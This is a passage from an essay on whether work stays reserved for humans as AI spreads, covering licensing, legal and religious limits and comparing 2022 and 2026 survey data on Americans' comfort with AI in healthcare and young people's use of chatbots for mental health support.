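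People may also turn to machines when professionals are unavailable. The New York lift strike gave owners a reason to automate, and a shortage of therapists could similarly push people towards chatbots. In *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* (Powell, 2026), Hao Yu of Harvard Medical School says only half of those with mental health needs receive treatment. A chatbot is patient and available without an appointment. A licensing rule that kept therapists scarce would make chatbots more attractive by comparison.

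People can vote to reserve a task for humans even if they would choose a machine when buying the service themselves. Someone who hires a human tutor pays the whole premium, whereas someone who votes for a law requiring human teachers pays almost nothing at the time. Everyone pays later through taxes or prices, but nobody can save money by switching to a machine. Such a law depends on continued majority support, and a large rise in the cost could change voters' minds.

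Cost and quality put less pressure on religious authorities to replace humans with machines. A church that believes it has no power to change who may be a priest can't consistently admit machines to the priesthood because they preach better. But its rules bind only people who accept its authority. If half its members left for congregations with AI preachers, its priests would all still be human, but they would have far fewer people to serve.

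Some legal rules survive mainly because they are hard to amend. The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1791, preserves the right to a jury in federal civil cases at common law where more than $20 is in dispute. That threshold has never changed, although $20 is now a trivial sum. Amending the Constitution normally takes two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states, so a small minority could keep juries human long after most people had stopped caring whether they were.

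Even so, the work can move elsewhere while the legal guarantee stays in place. The Constitution also guarantees juries in serious criminal cases, but only about 2 percent of federal criminal defendants now go to trial, because most plead guilty. If AI could predict verdicts reliably, even more might do so.

### Is acceptance of AI rising?

If people get used to AI as they did to automatic lifts, their objections should fade in repeated surveys. Pew Research Center's *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI* (2023) reported a survey from December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) covered the subject again for Pew in June 2026, in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*. The other figures for 2022 come from Healthcare Purchasing News' *Fast Stats*, The Hill's *Majority in new poll would be uncomfortable with health care provider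 relying* and the comparisons in the newer survey.

| American adults' views of AI in healthcare | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncomfortable with it in their own care | 60 percent | 60 percent |
| Comfortable with it in their own care | 39 percent | 30 percent |
| Expect better health outcomes | 38 percent | 37 percent |
| Expect worse health outcomes | 33 percent | 36 percent |
| Expect worse outcomes (adults under 30) | 29 percent | 45 percent |
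| Expect better outcomes (adults 65 and over) | 34 percent | 42 percent |

The fall in comfort may be smaller than it looks. Nearly everyone chose a side in 2022, while a tenth of people did not in 2026, possibly because the survey offered the answers differently. But there is no sign that discomfort faded as AI improved greatly between the two surveys. That is hard to reconcile with the Harvard Business School AI Institute's advice to business leaders that acceptance will follow as their models improve. The advice is based on Friis and Riley's survey, which asked respondents to imagine an AI that outperformed people. In real life, many people may not know or believe how good AI has become.

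Adults under 30 also became much more pessimistic, while those over 65 became more hopeful, which doesn't fit the idea that older people resist AI and younger ones accept it. Among upper-income adults, 55 percent expected better outcomes, compared with a quarter of lower-income adults. The people best able to pay for human doctors are thus the most optimistic about AI, though they may still want a doctor to use it for them. In the whole sample, only 5 percent would let AI decide insurance claims alone, and 46 percent wanted it to have no part in those decisions.

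AI use can rise without approval. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents/Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2 percent of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1 percent a year earlier. A similar share, 19.8 percent, had received counselling from a professional. These figures don't show that young people are replacing therapists with chatbots, because the two groups may overlap and asking a chatbot for advice once is very different from a course of therapy.

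More Americans think chatbots hurt people who use them for social and mental health support than think they help, according to *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026). *Mental health chatbots for kids?* (Powell, 2026) describes a survey in which 76 percent of parents were less than comfortable with such chatbots for children. But most of the young users in Yu's survey hadn't told any adult they were using one, and parents can't keep this role for humans if they don't know their children are using a machine.

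In a European survey of 300 therapists, 72 percent had at least one client who mentioned using AI for mental health, up from 65 percent a year earlier (Balick, 2026, *Clients are supplementing therapy with AI*). With a sample this small, chance could explain much of the increase. The clients were using AI alongside a therapist, which is compatible with a lasting preference for a human.

The labelling experiments on creative work can't show a trend because they used different works, prices and participants. The surveys on care and counselling each have only two data points, at most three and a half years apart, which is too little to show a lasting rise or fall in acceptance. Chatbot use among the young is growing quickly, but this may not predict how much work will stay human, just as a survey of New Yorkers in 1950 would have been a poor guide to how many lift operators the city would have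 in 1963.
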